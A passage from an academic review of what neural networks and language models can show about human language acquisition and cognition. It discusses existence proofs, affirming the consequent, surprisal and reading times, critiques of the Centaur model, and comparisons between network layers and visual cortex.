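If a network can learn something without sight or touch, then neither is necessary for learning it, as Millière points out. But if the network needed a trillion more words than a child hears, those extra words may have been essential, and the child doesn't have them. If the network failed, the failure would point clearly to the lack of sight or touch only if the network had everything else that a child has, and no network does.

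This is why Warstadt and Bowman think networks are best suited to showing that a supposed advantage isn't necessary. The researcher only has to remove the advantage and see whether the network still succeeds, without first building a network that learns just as a child does.

Their rule rests on two uncertain assumptions: that the child can learn at least as well as the network from the same material, and that extra resources do no harm. Howitt's model lost one kind of island after more training on another kind of sentence, so more experience can make a learner worse at something. A network that succeeds with a handicap is therefore not proof of what children can learn, but it is safer evidence than one that succeeds with an advantage.

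By this standard, the modest success of Yang and colleagues' networks on islands and binding is more relevant to children than anything a model trained on the internet can do. The networks learned from 50 million words that contained no direct evidence about either. They did poorly on yes/no questions, so nobody can cite them as proof that children don't need innate grammar, though the poor results don't show that children do need it.

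A network's failure is more informative when it had a large advantage over human learners. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues describe a pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best language model was right 57% of the time, and almost all the others scored below chance. Children seem to master the pattern after hearing at most 20 million words, presumably far less Icelandic than the models were trained on. A shortage of words therefore probably does not explain the failure, but a lack of conversation or too much English in the training text still might.

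### Explaining how something could happen

A successful existence proof provides what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about. Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation is a standard example. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argued in 2009 that people learned something from it even though Schelling didn't try to show that its coins and squares resembled an actual city. Many people had believed that segregation must result from strong racist preferences or systematic discrimination. The model gave them a reason to doubt that either was necessary, though it didn't show what had caused segregation anywhere.

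Grüne-Yanoff calls a model that doesn't resemble the world a minimal model. In his account, we learn from a minimal model when we justifiably change our confidence in a hypothesis about the world because of it. The model's scenario has to be credible, like the plot of a realistic novel, because otherwise anyone could refute any claim by making up a scenario.

Suzuki and Sugawara apply this to language models. Many claims in linguistics are about what is necessary or impossible, such as the claim that children could not acquire complex grammar without innate biases. A network that acquires complex grammar without such biases can lower a linguist's confidence in that claim, even if nothing inside the network corresponds to anything in a mind. How much that confidence should fall depends on background theories and linking hypotheses. Suzuki and Sugawara suggest that the evidence is stronger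 when networks with different architectures and training texts behave alike.

Some invented numbers show why the earlier doubts about shortcuts and advantages matter here. Suppose a linguist is 80% confident that X is necessary. If X is necessary, a network has a 30% chance of passing the test anyway, through a shortcut or an unfair advantage. If X isn't necessary, the chance is 60%. After the network passes, the linguist's confidence should be

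(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.67

If better controls reduce the chance of a misleading pass from 30% to 5%, the same result lowers the linguist's confidence to 0.25.

Suzuki and Sugawara's argument works best against the strong version of the poverty of the stimulus, which claims that no learner of any kind could acquire Y without X. Unlike Schelling's coins, which only stand for residents, a network is itself a learner, so one that acquires Y without X is a counterexample and doesn't have to represent anyone. The weaker version is about children, so a network can refute it only if it resembles a child in the relevant respects, which include at least the input it receives and what it can do with that input.

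### What linguists conclude from language models

According to Suzuki and Sugawara, Steven Piantadosi argues that language models acquire syntax and meaning by predicting words, without explicit rules or innate grammar, and that this undermines central assumptions of Chomsky's approach. Piantadosi also proposes treating the models as theories of human language. The argument is an existence proof, and it has considerable force against the strong claim that language cannot be learned without innate grammar. The proposal goes further because it treats one way language can arise as the way it does arise in people.

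Ziv and colleagues reject the second proposal partly because people distinguish ungrammatical sentences from those that are merely difficult or unlikely. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is very hard to understand, but linguists consider it grammatical and blame the difficulty on limited working memory. A language model assigns the sentence a single probability, which doesn't show whether the sentence is ungrammatical or merely difficult or unlikely.

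Kodner and others, by contrast, consider language models irrelevant to human language. They argue that the models need vastly more data than people do and predict without explaining. They compare the models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions accurately by adding circles to circles but did not explain why planets move. The comparison supports their point about explanation, but not their claim of irrelevance. Ptolemy's system would have refuted any claim that no Earth-centred system could predict the planets' positions, even though it was wrong about the heavens.

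Futrell and Mahowald want a position between these two. They regard language models as a proof of concept for theories in which grammar is a matter of degree and emerges from use, not as a replacement for linguistic theory. They accept that innate restrictions may exist, but think linguists can no longer argue that learning would be impossible without them. Lidz and Howitt doubt that this is a middle position, and Heinz and Rawski call its centrism an illusion.

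Futrell and Mahowald concede that the weaker poverty argument survives in some form, because networks still need far more text than children. But they reply that nobody has shown that innate grammar closes the gap. Networks with built-in sentence structure learn somewhat more efficiently, but still need far more data than people do. Futrell and Mahowald also complain that formal linguistics has not produced a rival that learns language as well in practice. The complaint is reasonable, but the lack of a rival doesn't show that children learn without innate grammar. Lidz and Howitt also point to explicit models of acquisition that, unlike language models, explain why infants learn some things before others. For example, infants grasp how a verb relates to its nearby subject and object at 15 to 16 months, a few months before they can connect a question word with a distant verb.

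Futrell and Mahowald narrow their conclusion in their response to the commentaries. They write that language models count against the view that innate biases must be specific to language and absolute, not against innate biases as such. The evidence supports this version much better, as long as "must" applies to learners in general rather than to children learning from the input a child receives.

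Ziv and colleagues describe a more indirect use of the models, the Proxy View, in which a language model stands in for a theory of human language rather than being one itself. The theory would assume weaker linguistic biases than Chomsky's but could still distinguish what is grammatical from what is likely. If a network without strong linguistic biases learns a pattern from a realistic amount of text, the theory might explain how children learn it too. If the network fails, the theory becomes less plausible. Ziv and colleagues think current models, which failed most of their tests, lend the theory no support.

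The Proxy View avoids treating GPT-2 as a child, but it adds a step to the surrogative reasoning. The network has to represent the theory, which has to represent the child. When the network fails, the result is especially hard to interpret, because the theory might include abilities that the network lacks. Ziv and colleagues complain that those who seem to hold this view have not said what the theory is, so nobody can yet check whether GPT-2 resembles it in the respects that matter.

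## What a match with human behaviour shows

An existence proof needs only a network that succeeds. But some networks also make the same mistakes as people, or have difficulty with the same sentences, and researchers often take these similarities as a sign that the networks work the way people do. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) lists this inference among six common fallacies about language models.

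### Affirming the consequent

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, put the reasoning into logical form. In plain words, it runs:

- If the network works as people do, it will behave as they do.
- It behaves as they do.
- Therefore, it works as they do.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. By the same reasoning, a wet street would prove that it had rained, although a street-cleaning lorry may have wet it. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent.

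The argument would be valid if its first premise were reversed to say that a network that behaves as people do also works as they do. Image classifiers are evidence against the reversed premise. They agree with people about ordinary photographs, yet a change to the pixels that no person can see may lead one to label a panda a gibbon. If agreement on ordinary photographs guaranteed that a classifier works as people do, it would also label the altered photograph a panda.

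Guest and Martin also noticed that researchers conclude a network is like people when it matches human behaviour, but usually conclude that it needs different training or an extra mechanism when it doesn't. A claim of similarity isn't really being tested if matches count for it but mismatches don't count against it.

### Two clocks and a porcelain cup

The fallacy matters because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time. One contains clockwork and the other a microchip, so you can't learn how one works by opening the other.

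Some philosophers have concluded that psychologists can ignore brains and networks, since the same mind could run on many kinds of machinery. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, think this doesn't follow. People can play chess with plastic pieces, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand, so a pawn doesn't have to be made of any particular material. But someone who watched a game without knowing the rules might notice that the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, and correctly guess that they all move in the same way. The physical details of one game can therefore provide clues to the rules, even though another game might lack those details. A network's details can likewise suggest a hypothesis about people, but someone then has to check whether people follow the same rules as the network.

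In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025) criticise the broader idea that cognitive scientists can reverse engineer the mind by building something that matches it. They distinguish reverse engineering a substance from reverse engineering a computer. Europeans spent centuries trying to reproduce Chinese porcelain, using glass, soapstone and animal bones. They needed only a material with all of porcelain's relevant properties. Engineers in the Soviet Union and the Eastern Bloc reverse engineered a computer, IBM's System/360. But two computers can run the same programs on different circuits, so physical resemblance is a poor guide to what a computer is doing.

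According to Guest and colleagues, researchers who correlate a network with people and treat a high correlation as success are treating the mind as a substance. Many of these researchers also say that the mind is a kind of computer, which commits them to multiple realisability, and Guest and colleagues argue that the two positions are incompatible. They add that neither kind of reverse engineering suits a mind, because nobody engineered it.

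This is a good argument against stopping at a correlation. The porcelain example supports it more strongly than it needs to, because the bone china that Josiah Spode first made in 1794 contains ash from cattle bones, and his success revealed nothing about the Chinese recipe. But the argument doesn't show that a correlation is worthless as one piece of evidence among several.

### How much a match should count

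A match with human behaviour can make it more likely that a network and people share a mechanism, but it doesn't prove that they do, just as a wet street is evidence that it rained but not proof. The less often other mechanisms would produce the same match, the stronger the evidence.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a network shares people's mechanism for some task, and that a network with that mechanism would match people on a test 90% of the time. If networks with other mechanisms pass the test 60% of the time, then after a match the probability should be

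(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27

If they pass only 10% of the time, it should be

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

The network did equally well in both cases, but the second match is much stronger evidence. With the clocks, a match is no evidence, because any working clock shows the right time whatever is inside it. Both chances are therefore 100%, and the probability stays at 0.2.

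Researchers who explain failures away lose useful evidence. By the same arithmetic, a failure on the easier test should lower the probability from 0.2 to about 0.06, a bigger change than the rise after a success.

Guest and Martin anticipated this reply and think that probabilistic reasoning faces the same limits, because its premises also have to be true of the world. They are right that the premises matter. Here the premises are the 60% and the 10%, and a researcher who has tested only one network can't tell which is closer to the truth. To find out, the researcher has to give the test to rival models, as Lake and Baroni did when they found that a symbolic model predicted people's answers about as well as their network.

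Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that the field needs what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests. Mayo discusses their paper in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. Her minimum requirement is that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of exposing the claim's flaws. This approach doesn't need a prior probability like the 0.2 above, but it raises the same question of whether the network would have passed even if the claim were false.

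In one of their examples, people and a network learned to classify objects made of several parts from labelled examples. The category depended on how the parts were arranged, such as which part was above another, but nobody told them this. The network seemed to do as well as people. The researchers then swapped the positions of the same parts. People changed their answers but the network didn't, so it had been relying on the parts alone. The first test couldn't have revealed this because a learner could pass it by using either the parts or their arrangement.

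Bowers and colleagues blame the shortage of such tests partly on reviewers and editors, who they say prefer studies that report similarities. Another difficulty is that a test can be severe only against rival explanations that somebody has thought of. Nobody had a reason to swap parts around, for example, until someone suspected that a network might use the parts but ignore their arrangement.

### From a network's output to a human measure

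To say whether a network's output matches human behaviour, a researcher needs a linking hypothesis, a stated rule for converting one into the other. For example, the rule might relate the probability a language model gives a word to the 300 milliseconds a person takes to read it. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) makes the linking hypothesis the second of four stages in comparing networks with people. Its running example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which shapes change according to a rule and the solver picks the missing one.

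1. The researcher adapts the task. Webb and colleagues, whose study supplies the example, replaced the shapes with digits so that a language model could read the puzzles.
2. The researcher states the linking hypothesis. The simplest is that the option the model picks counts as its answer, just as it would for a person.
3. The researcher compares the results with human data. The comparison should focus on the conditions that separate rival theories, because a good average can hide a failure on exactly those conditions.
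4. The researcher compares several models, or altered versions of one, to find out which features the match depends on.

A match in one model shows at most that such a match is possible, according to Shah and colleagues. They also warn that a match may disappear under a different linking hypothesis. "The network behaves like people" is therefore an incomplete claim until someone says how they made the comparison. The common options all have weaknesses:

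| Measured in the network | Compared with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between internal representations | Typicality ratings or response times | The result depends on which layer and which measure of distance the researcher picks |
| Probability of each word | Reading times | Different models give different probabilities |
| Answers to the instructions people receive | People's answers | Small changes in wording can change the model's answers |
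| Length of the reasoning a model writes before it answers | Response times | The written reasoning may not be what produced the answer |

### Surprisal and reading times

The second row of the table has become one of the standard ways to compare language models with readers. A word's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

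A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Surprisal Theory, which John Hale introduced in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that words with higher surprisal are harder to process and so take longer to read.

Using the logarithm of a word's probability to predict reading time makes a claim about readers. A drop in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 adds one bit of surprisal, and so does a drop from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000. If reading time rises linearly with surprisal, both drops slow the reader equally. If it changes linearly with probability instead, the first drop slows the reader 500 times as much as the second. Researchers still disagree about which is right, as Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) recount in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, and some think both relationships contribute.

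A network's skill at a task is a poor guide to how well it matches people. Larger language models predict text better than smaller ones but can predict people's reading times worse, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues cite reports that GPT-2, a small and old model, gives the strongest correlations with reading times. One possible reason is that a model trained on trillions of words can predict rare names and phrases that slow down most readers.

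Buxó-Lugo and colleagues then looked at how three models of similar size reach their probabilities. They compared the models with people's guesses at how to continue 3,085 unfinished sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". Of the three, Pythia most closely matched how often people guessed each word, with a correlation of 0.45. Its final probabilities also correlated strongly with GPT-2's, at 0.92.

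The two models looked very different inside. The researchers applied each model's final output step to its earlier layers to see which words it would have predicted if it had stopped there. For a sentence about what had damaged Easter Island's ecosystem, an early layer of Pythia produced strings of brackets and other punctuation, while GPT-2's first layer produced common words such as "the" and "a". Pythia's probabilities for likely words rose gradually from layer to layer, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the end. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat surprisal values from different models as interchangeable.

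The method may exaggerate the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia. GPT-2 uses the same weights for input and output words, while Pythia uses separate weights for each. Pythia's early layers could therefore hold useful information that its output step can't decode, and the researchers attribute much of Pythia's pattern to this design. The human data were also people's guesses, not reading times. But even if the models differ less than they appear to, their outputs are nearly identical, so nobody could tell from the outputs which model is closer to a human reader.

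An error in a popular dataset shows how easy it can be to match reading times. In the original release of the Natural Stories Corpus, which more than 120 papers cite, the reading times were misaligned with the text by one word. Surprisal still predicted them successfully, perhaps partly because readers often slow down on the word after a difficult one. Surprisal could pass this test with the times attached to the wrong words, so it was not a severe test of a theory about how hard each word is.

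### Centaur

Reading time is only one measure of one activity. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to use a single network, Centaur, to match human behaviour across much of experimental psychology.

Centaur's developers wrote out the data from 160 experiments as text, recording trial by trial what each participant saw, chose and was told. The collection, Psych-101, has 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. The developers then froze the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained additional ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. Only the participants' responses counted towards the training objective, so Centaur learned to predict what people would do and not how experimenters word their instructions.

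Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They also tried it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. Their score is the average surprisal of people's actual choices, using natural logarithms, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
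| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar kind of gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None tested |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the 14 hand-built cognitive models, most of which were specific to one kind of task. Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment. Its uncertainty about a choice also predicted how long people took to make it.

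These results are impressive, but the cognitive models were at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues gave each one a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to adjust its predictions, for example to someone who rarely tries anything new. In the task with three options, the cognitive model also used parameters from a task with two. Its score of 0.98 is only slightly better than the 1.10 obtained by giving each option a probability of one third.

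Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than generating a whole session of humanlike behaviour. Suppose people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A model that always predicts a repeat will be right 80% of the time, but if it generates a session from its own predictions, it will make the same choice throughout. Binz and colleagues therefore also tested Centaur with its own earlier choices as input, instead of a person's. In a task where people choose between two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points per choice, close to people's 52.8, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did.

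*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports less success with the same kind of test. People explored more when they had more trials left to use what they learned, but Centaur did not. When the better option switched without warning, some of Centaur's runs never adapted. Centaur still predicted next choices well on these tasks, so its failure to reproduce the effects they were designed to measure could not be seen from the standard score.

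### Removing the task

Other critics asked what information Centaur's predictions depend on. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) separated the task description from the record of earlier choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models without any task description, and on other tasks it did worse than them when it couldn't see the earlier choices. Xie and Zhu suspect that it relies on patterns in people's sequences of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, and doesn't respond to the task itself.

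Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In separate tests, they removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, and replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the choices. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions, although it did best when the text was intact.

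The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. The text after it was a real participant's record, in which the person kept pressing other keys. Anyone predicting that person's next choice would soon stop expecting J, however well they understood the instruction. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) makes the related point that Centaur has a single task across all 160 experiments. It continues a written account of someone else taking part, rather than taking part itself.

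The result with only the choices is harder to dismiss. It shows that a network can beat an established cognitive model using only a sequence of key presses, with no information about what they were for. This also counts against the cognitive models, and it means that beating them is weak evidence that a network has captured how people think.

In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers describes another test of Centaur. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur could often recall 256. It also gave accurate responses with a reaction time of one millisecond, or any other time the researchers requested. *Nature*, which had published Centaur, rejected Bowers and colleagues' critique. By Bowers's account, the editor wrote that Centaur's authors had acknowledged that the model isn't a theory, and that nobody should expect it to reproduce human behaviour in extreme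 situations. Bowers replies that a limited short-term memory is hardly an extreme thing to expect from a model of human memory.

The first half of the editor's reply is consistent with Binz and colleagues' original paper, which describes turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step. When the paper came out, Binz also said that other researchers needed to validate the model (Whalen, *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*). The team had not responded to questions about Liu and Ding's study when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. Chris Burr, an outside researcher, told Live Science that the study doesn't refute the wider project but does shift the burden of proof.

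The Centaur paper's title calls the model one of "human cognition", and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reads the paper as treating matching behaviour as a sign of matching cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls this a category error. It describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, which could probably do just as well on any data with statistical regularities, whether or not people produced them. If Centaur's developers agree that it isn't a theory, much of the remaining dispute is about what to call it, and the rest is about whether its predictions use the information that people use.

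### The same fit from a much smaller network

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, took up that question with 14 smaller language models, which they trained on Psych-101. They tested eight of them on 27 experiments, removing more of the text at each step. Their measure of what survives is

R = (ln k − score with text removed) / (ln k − original score)

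where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. With two options, guessing scores 0.69. A network whose score worsened from 0.44 to 0.48 would have R = 0.21/0.25 = 0.84, so it would have kept 84% of its advantage over guessing. The averages were:

| What the network received | R |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The layout and choices, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of what people saw and were told | −0.12 |
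| Little more than the choices | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made the networks only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found, but removing the content of the trials eliminated their advantage. Oh and Gobet conclude that the networks rely mainly on what participants saw and were told, and that the success with choices alone was specific to a few tasks.

The negative scores are a reason for some caution. A network with no useful information could still score zero by guessing, so a score below zero means that the altered text made its predictions worse than guessing. Some of the damage may therefore come from text that looked unlike anything in training. But a second test supports the conclusion. Shuffling the earlier trials changed the networks' predictions in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer, but hardly changed them in a task where each judgement was independent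 of the others. A network that had learned only a crude habit, such as expecting people to repeat themselves, would be unlikely to show this difference. These tests used smaller networks rather than Centaur itself, though the smaller networks learned from the same data in nearly the same way.

The small networks also predicted the behaviour of new participants as well as the large one. A model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the researchers' own reproduction of Centaur, which has more than 100 times as many, as long as training could adjust enough additional weights. But the larger models did clearly better on experiments outside Psych-101. Networks that fit familiar experiments equally well can therefore differ considerably in what they predict for new ones.

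Oh and Gobet think all these networks may be close to a noise ceiling, the best score any model could achieve when people are partly unpredictable. If people choose one option 70% of the time and nothing reveals when they will switch, even a perfect model can't score better than 0.61. On this view, the networks show how much of people's behaviour a theory could still explain, but they don't explain it themselves.

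Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur in this way. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings. A language model proposed that people were choosing the product with more positive ratings and breaking ties by following the most reliable expert. This rule fitted the choices worse than Centaur did, scoring 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule got wrong. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. A new model that blended the two parts of the rule scored 71.7. Centaur's match with people helped the researchers find what the rule had missed, but the explanation came from the new model, which was simple enough to write down.

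### A fair comparison

A mismatch can be as misleading as a match if the network and the people did different tasks. Shah and colleagues recommend that an adapted experiment keep the distinctions that made the original informative, including the wrong answers people could choose and the range of difficulty. Instructions need the same care. A small language model that gives grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones may still do badly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, because answering questions about sentences is a separate skill.

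Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns about "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. For example, psychologists have compared children sitting on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees facing a stranger of another species through Plexiglas, and interpreted the difference in scores as a difference in intelligence.

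Critics of neural networks can make similar mistakes when they say that a child learns to recognise a toy from one example while a network needs thousands. Human vision takes in at least ten distinct images a second, so ten minutes with a toy provides about 6,000 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and Buckner estimates that the child may have had tens of thousands of training examples. This narrows the gap for vision. For language, which Buckner leaves aside, even a thousand replays of everything a person hears wouldn't close the gap.

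Some apparent differences between people and networks come from the response options. Networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, which seems unlike human vision, but the networks had to choose a label, while people can say that a pattern looks like nothing. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a list of labels too, the participants were good at guessing which one the network had picked. People and networks may therefore agree about what a pattern resembles, even though only people could say it wasn't that thing.

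In Bowers's digit test, Centaur is supposed to predict what a person will do, and a person who has just heard 256 digits will forget most of them. The test might seem unfair for a similar reason, because the digits remain in the text that Centaur can draw on, while a person has to remember them. Anyone could repeat 256 digits from a written list. But that objection would apply only if the question were whether Centaur has a better memory than people.

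## When a network would explain how people actually think

A network that matched people on every behavioural test, and forgot digits after about the seventh as they do, might still use a different mechanism. To explain how people think, it would have to provide a how-actually explanation, which identifies the mechanism that produces the behaviour in people. Philosophers have tried to say what such an explanation requires, and neuroscientists have compared networks with brains to see whether any network provides one.

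### Parts that do the work

Lobsters find food by following chemicals in the water. In 2000, Grasso and others proposed that each antenna drives the motor organs on the opposite side of the body, and drives them harder the more chemical it detects, so that the animal turns towards the source. They built a robot with two sensors and two wheels connected in this way. It could trace a chemical trail to a pipe 60 centimetres away but not to one 100 centimetres away, so they rejected the hypothesis. *Co-Simulations of Brain Language Processing using Neural Language Models* (Angius, Perconti and colleagues, 2024) uses the robot to illustrate how researchers traditionally test ideas about cognition with machines. If the robot had succeeded, it would have shown that this wiring is enough to find food, but researchers would still have had to check whether lobsters have it.

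The mechanistic account of explanation requires that last step. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes the philosopher Stuart Glennan's minimal definition, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model explains a phenomenon when its variables correspond to the parts and activities of the mechanism responsible, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. Craver uses the term "phenomenal model" for a model that gets only the inputs and outputs right.

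The same equations can move from one category to the other as people learn what their terms stand for. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley fitted equations to voltage changes in the giant nerve fibres of squid. The equations described the nerve impulse accurately, but their terms for "activation" and "inactivation" stood for nothing anyone had identified, so Craver denied that they were a full mechanistic explanation. Cao and Yamins (2021) recount in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that all sides agree the model is mechanistic once its terms are taken to stand for subunits of ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane.

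### Two requirements for a network

The units in a trained network don't fire in spikes, and no brain is known to learn by backpropagation, so the network can seem unlikely to explain how people think. Cao and Yamins reply that neuroscientists also ignore most biological detail. For example, a researcher who records only how often each neuron fires is already treating the brain as a network of units that pass numbers to one another. Cao and Yamins propose two requirements for deciding which details a model can leave out.

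The first condition is that the model must run. It has to produce the behaviour being studied when given new inputs of the kind the real system receives, including people's errors if the researcher wants to explain those. A diagram of the visual system with one box for each brain area may be accurate, but it can't tell a cat from a lorry in a photograph, so it leaves out too much.

The second is that the model's internal activity must correspond to the brain's. No two brains have the same neurons, so Cao and Yamins require only the kind of correspondence that holds between two members of the same species. For higher visual areas they provisionally take this to be a linear map, which treats a neuron's response as a weighted sum of responses in the other animal:

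response = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …

Here each r is the response of one neuron in the other animal and each a is a fixed weight. Suppose two neurons in one monkey fire 10 and 4 times a second when it sees a picture of a face, and 2 and 8 times a second when it sees a house. A neuron in a second monkey fires 7 times a second for the face and 5 for the house, which fits if both weights are 0.5. If a third picture makes the first monkey's neurons fire 6 and 12 times a second, the second monkey's neuron should fire 9 times. Only the third picture tests the map, because two weights can nearly always fit two pictures. To test a network, the researcher puts its units in place of the first monkey's neurons.

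A linear map can't make just any two things match. It shouldn't be able to turn one stage of visual processing into the next, because each stage transforms the previous one non-linearly. By this measure, recordings from the same area in two monkeys are much more alike than recordings from two different areas in one monkey. The requirement also excludes a network with a single enormous hidden layer, which could in principle give all the right answers but has nothing that corresponds to a series of brain areas.

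### The visual system

Vision is the strongest case for such a correspondence. In people and monkeys, signals from the eye pass through a series of areas that includes V1, where many neurons respond to edges, then V4, and finally inferior temporal cortex (IT), which supports object recognition. Cao and Yamins discuss networks that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories without any brain data. In one with seven layers, the top layer was the best predictor of neurons in IT, and layer five was the best predictor of neurons in V4. In human brain scans, early layers most resembled the early visual areas. The network also predicted IT better than a model that was given the correct category of each picture, so the match doesn't come only from categorizing the pictures correctly.

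The predicted and actual responses in IT had a correlation of about 0.7. According to work that was then unpublished, one monkey's responses predict another's with a correlation of about 0.8, which Cao and Yamins treat as the noise ceiling. They put the corrected result at about 87% of the variance, although dividing 0.7 by 0.8 and squaring gives 77%. By either figure, the network predicts most of the variance that a second monkey's responses would. Cao and Yamins conclude that such networks can be mechanistic models, though imperfect ones that lack, for instance, the brain's feedback connections.

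Newer studies show that many networks achieve this kind of match. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared over 600 networks with eight datasets, from electrode recordings in macaques to brain scans of people. Networks trained on more images predicted the brain data better, but the gains levelled off in every dataset. Architecture mattered most in networks with little training. CORnet-S, whose connections loop back somewhat as the brain's do, scored well early in training, while transformers scored lower at first but could later overtake it.

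These results strengthen the case for vision, because the match doesn't depend on one species or one recording method. But if a transformer without loops scores about as well as a network modelled on the brain, the score can't show which of them is built like a brain. The score also depends on how much brain data researchers have to fit the map, and adding more data produced the largest gains.

A more serious problem is that very different networks would pass Cao and Yamins's second requirement. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips. With a linear map, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every visual area, even though these networks differed widely in architecture, training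 data and objective.

The researchers therefore added a test. One person's V1 closely resembles another person's V1 and resembles other areas to varying degrees. Every area has its own profile of resemblances, which is much the same from person to person, so a layer that works like V1 should have V1's profile. Höfling and colleagues measured resemblance in this test mainly by comparing which pairs of clips produced similar activity, as Mehrer and colleagues had done with pictures. No network reproduced the profiles as well as one brain reproduced another's. The V-JEPA 2 networks, which had the best overall scores, did poorly on most areas. Under a linear map, they matched V1 and much later areas about equally well, which a good model of V1 shouldn't do.

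Testing how well the network predicts the brain and how well the brain predicts the network may help. A network that had every response a brain has, plus a thousand others, would predict the brain perfectly, but the brain could not predict the network. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, including Cao and Yamins, 2025) tested both directions on networks whose training encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in visual cortex tend to. These networks predicted the brain about as well as ordinary networks did, but the brain predicted them clearly better than it predicted ordinary ones. However, recordings always miss some neurons, so a brain may fail to predict a network's unit only because nobody recorded the relevant cells.

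An experiment by Sexton and Love is harder to reconcile with the idea that layers correspond to stages. They fed recorded brain activity into a network and tested how well it could then categorise images. According to *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, even activity from earlier brain areas supported good performance only when fed into a high layer. A middle layer may therefore predict V4 activity without performing V4's function. Image networks evidently contain much of the information that the visual system does, but the evidence that they process it in the same stages is weaker now than when Cao and Yamins wrote.

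### Language in the brain

Suzuki and Sugawara apply both requirements to language models and conclude that current models meet neither. On behaviour, they cite a 2024 study by Huang and others on sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which lead readers to expect the wrong structure. The study found that these sentences slow people down much more than a model's surprisal predicts. The models also fail as explanations of how children acquire language, because they don't receive the input that children do.

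Suzuki and Sugawara discuss a 2021 study by Schrimpf and others, in which transformers predicted a substantial part of the explainable brain activity in people reading or hearing sentences. Untrained transformers, with random weights, also predicted some of it. Feghhi and others reanalysed the same brain scans in 2024 and argued that simple variables, such as sentence length and word position, account for much of the transformers' success. If so, a network that tracks word position would predict brain activity well without understanding anything.

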